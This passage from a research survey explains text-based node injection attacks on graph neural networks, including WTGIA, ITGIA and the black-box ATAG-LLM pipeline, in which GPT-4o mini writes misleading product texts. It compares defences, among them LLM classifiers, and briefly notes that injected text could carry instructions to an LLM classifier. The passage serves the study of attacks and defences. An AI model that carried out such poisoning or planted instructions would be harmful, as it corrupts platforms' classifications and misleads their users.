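
The text should also avoid the other words in the 500-word vocabulary. With Llama 3, an open model, the program blocks these words as the model writes. As printed, the formula multiplies their scores by zero, which would not always block them, because zero can still be higher than the scores of other words. A working version would have to give them very low scores instead. GPT-3.5 is a closed model, so the attacker can only specify which words to include.

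A check for similar neighbours gives little protection against this method. Suppose the target paper contains $k$ words from the vocabulary and the injected paper contains $m$. If they share $a$ words, their cosine similarity is $a/\sqrt{mk}$. To reach a threshold $c$, the injected paper needs at least $c\sqrt{mk}$ shared words, so the number left for harmful words is at most

$$b = m - c\sqrt{mk}.$$

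An average Cora paper contains about 30 words from the vocabulary. If the injected paper contains 40 and the similarity threshold is 0.1, four shared words are enough to meet it, and the attacker can use the other 36 to mislead the model. A threshold of 0.5 still leaves the attacker 22 words.

A longer list of words makes the attack stronger on paper but harder to write. The table shows how GPT-3.5 handled this on Cora.

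| Words requested | Share used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| about 30 | 84% | 54 |
| 50 | 81% | 43 |
| 75 | 66% | 39 |
| 100 | 53% | 36 |

As the list of words GPT-3.5 had to include grew, the model left out more of them and the text became more predictable. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack worked best at around 50 words. Asking the language model to stay within the dataset's subjects weakened the attack. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are now old, and newer models could probably include more of the words.

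Layer normalisation had been effective against earlier attacks that injected vectors of unusual length. It protected less well against WTGIA, because vectors derived from real text have ordinary lengths.

### When the defender encodes the text differently

An attacker who uploads a paper can't choose how the platform will encode it. Lei and colleagues tested the effect of this by designing texts for one encoder and having the defender use another. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora.

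| Injected text | Bag of words | GTR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.48 | 87.19 |
| ITGIA, designed for GTR | 84.85 | 66.70 |
| WTGIA, designed for a bag of words | 48.32 | 78.15 |

WTGIA lowered accuracy by 38 points when the defender used the encoder the attacker expected, and by 9 when the defender used GTR. The accuracy loss from ITGIA fell from 20 points to less than 2 when the defender used a different encoder from the one expected, probably because ITGIA's strange texts contain few words from the defender's vocabulary.

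The same thing happened on larger graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, WTGIA's strongest version lowered accuracy by 18 points with a bag of words and 7 with GTR. On a Reddit graph of 33,434 nodes, one version lowered it by 8 points with a bag of words and 1.4 with GTR. The effect with GTR on Reddit was small, although Lei and colleagues describe the transfer to GTR on these graphs as good.

WTGIA also did little damage as a baseline in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), lowering one GCN's accuracy from 85.48% to 83.85%. The paper's own attack, which changes both text and structure, lowered it to 71.33%. Different budgets may explain part of the gap from the earlier results.

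A defender therefore gains some protection by keeping the encoder secret or changing it regularly. An attacker could design text against several encoders at once, but the text would have to satisfy more constraints.

### A language model as the classifier

The defender can also replace the GNN with a language model that receives the text of the target and some of its neighbours. Lei and colleagues tested this defence against the strongest version of WTGIA for each graph. "With examples" means the prompt also included some labelled papers.

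| | Clean, with neighbours | Clean, no neighbours | Attacked, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78.64 | 67.90 | 74.81 |
| Citeseer | 69.18 | 59.53 | 67.71 |
| Pubmed | 89.80 | 89.80 | 89.30 |
| Cora, with examples | 79.51 | 66.54 | 72.71 |
| Citeseer, with examples | 73.90 | 66.67 | 68.44 |
| Pubmed, with examples | 84.50 | 80.00 | 80.20 |

The attack lowered the language model's accuracy by between 0.5 and 7 points. The "no neighbours" column gives results for a fallback that injected papers cannot affect, like the MLP in earlier experiments. On Pubmed without examples, neighbours did not improve accuracy, so the defender could ignore them without losing any. On Cora, the language model was about eight points less accurate than a GCN on clean data, which is a large loss if attacks are rare.

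These results may make the defence look stronger than it is, because the attacker designed the injected papers for a GNN. *TrustGLM* (2025) attacked the text of existing nodes in systems that combine language models with graphs, and found that systems that rely most on text tend to be the most vulnerable. GraphTranslator, which makes more use of the graph, still had an attack success rate of 24.19% on Cora. An injected paper's text also goes into the classifier's prompt, so an attacker could include instructions to the language model. Lei and colleagues did not test this.

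Using a language model only as the encoder for a GNN seems safer against changes to text. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) found that text attacks had limited effects, much smaller than those of structural attacks. In *GRAPHTEXTACK*, altering the text of existing nodes usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. These results do not rule out a stronger effect from injection, because an injection attacker can write all of a new node's text and also add links.

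### A black-box attack that writes product descriptions

WTGIA needs a surrogate model to choose its words. *Navigating the Black Box* introduced ATAG-LLM, which relies mainly on a language model.

1. Train a small surrogate GCN on the available labels. Use GNNExplainer, a tool that estimates which nodes a prediction depends on, to find the most important nodes near the target.
2. Ask GPT-4o mini to write a new product's text with three prompts. One asks for a text unlike the target's, another also gives examples to imitate, and the last asks for a blend of the examples. The text must belong to one of the dataset's categories.
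3. Repeat this for a second round, which gives six candidates, and choose the one least similar to the target and its important neighbours.
4. Link the new product to the target, or to an important neighbour if direct links are not allowed.

The similarity of a candidate $a$ to the target $t$ is

$$s(a) = 0.9\,\mathrm{sim}(x_t, x_a) + 0.1\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_a),$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of node $i$. HAO rewards similarity, but this attack minimises it and relies on the required category to keep the text plausible.

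The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified when the attacker injects 20 products per target, each product with one link. The model had classified every target correctly before the attack. "Random text" is a baseline in which a language model writes about a given topic without any attempt to mislead the GNN. EGNNGuard is the homophily defender called EGuard earlier.

| Attack | Books, GCN | Books, EGNNGuard | Fitness, GCN | Fitness, EGNNGuard |
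|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA (vectors) | 42.71 | 17.14 | 41.34 | 5.85 |
| G2A2C (vectors) | 33.33 | 30.92 | 69.92 | 34.15 |
| WTGIA | 20.00 | 14.00 | 10.37 | 4.02 |
| Random text | 36.72 | 43.00 | 42.28 | 78.46 |
| ATAG-LLM | 36.23 | 51.21 | 91.06 | 93.90 |

Against the GCN, ATAG-LLM did far better than every other attack on fitness products, but random text did just as well as ATAG-LLM on history books. The paper suggests that a language model has more room to write something far from the target in book descriptions, which are about ten times as long as the fitness titles.

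Surprisingly, ATAG-LLM did better against EGNNGuard than against the undefended GCN. The paper attributes this to the attack's ability to go unnoticed, but random text, which was not designed to go unnoticed, also did better against EGNNGuard. The defence may be poorly suited to these features. Both datasets encode text with BERT, which tends to give unrelated English texts fairly similar vectors, so a defence that filters out dissimilar neighbours may have little to remove.

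The attacker also selects candidates with the same text features that the target model uses. Lei and colleagues had already shown how much less effective an attack can become when the defender changes the encoder, but *Navigating the Black Box* does not test this. The attack budget is also generous. Products in Fitness-small have at most about eight links on average, so 20 fake products would outnumber the average product's real neighbours.

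ATAG-LLM shows that readable text can mislead a GNN under favourable conditions. The text is the easiest part of the attack to reproduce on a real shopping site, because sellers write the product titles but customers' behaviour creates the links.

### Evidence from live platforms

Fake accounts and fabricated papers can inflate follower and citation counts without changing a GNN's predictions. A fake paper adds one to the citation count of every paper it cites, regardless of its text. Inflated counts are therefore not evidence of the attacks studied here. To establish such an attack, investigators would have to show that new nodes changed a GNN's prediction and that someone designed them to do so.

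*GRAPHTEXTACK* mentions fake products that manipulate recommendations and fraudulent papers that influence scholarly metrics, but documents no case of either. The credit-score fraud described by Wang, Luo and colleagues is also hypothetical. Neither paper reports an optimised injection against a GNN on a live platform, nor do *Intruding with Words* and *Navigating the Black Box*. All four tested their attacks on existing datasets, where adding a link needs no one's consent and no moderator reads the text.

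An incident could also be hard to recognise, because a company that finds a group of fake accounts can delete them without learning how their owner chose the links. Careful design may not always be necessary, since two baselines, the preferential attack and the random product texts, both caused many errors. An ordinary spam campaign might therefore mislead a GNN by accident.
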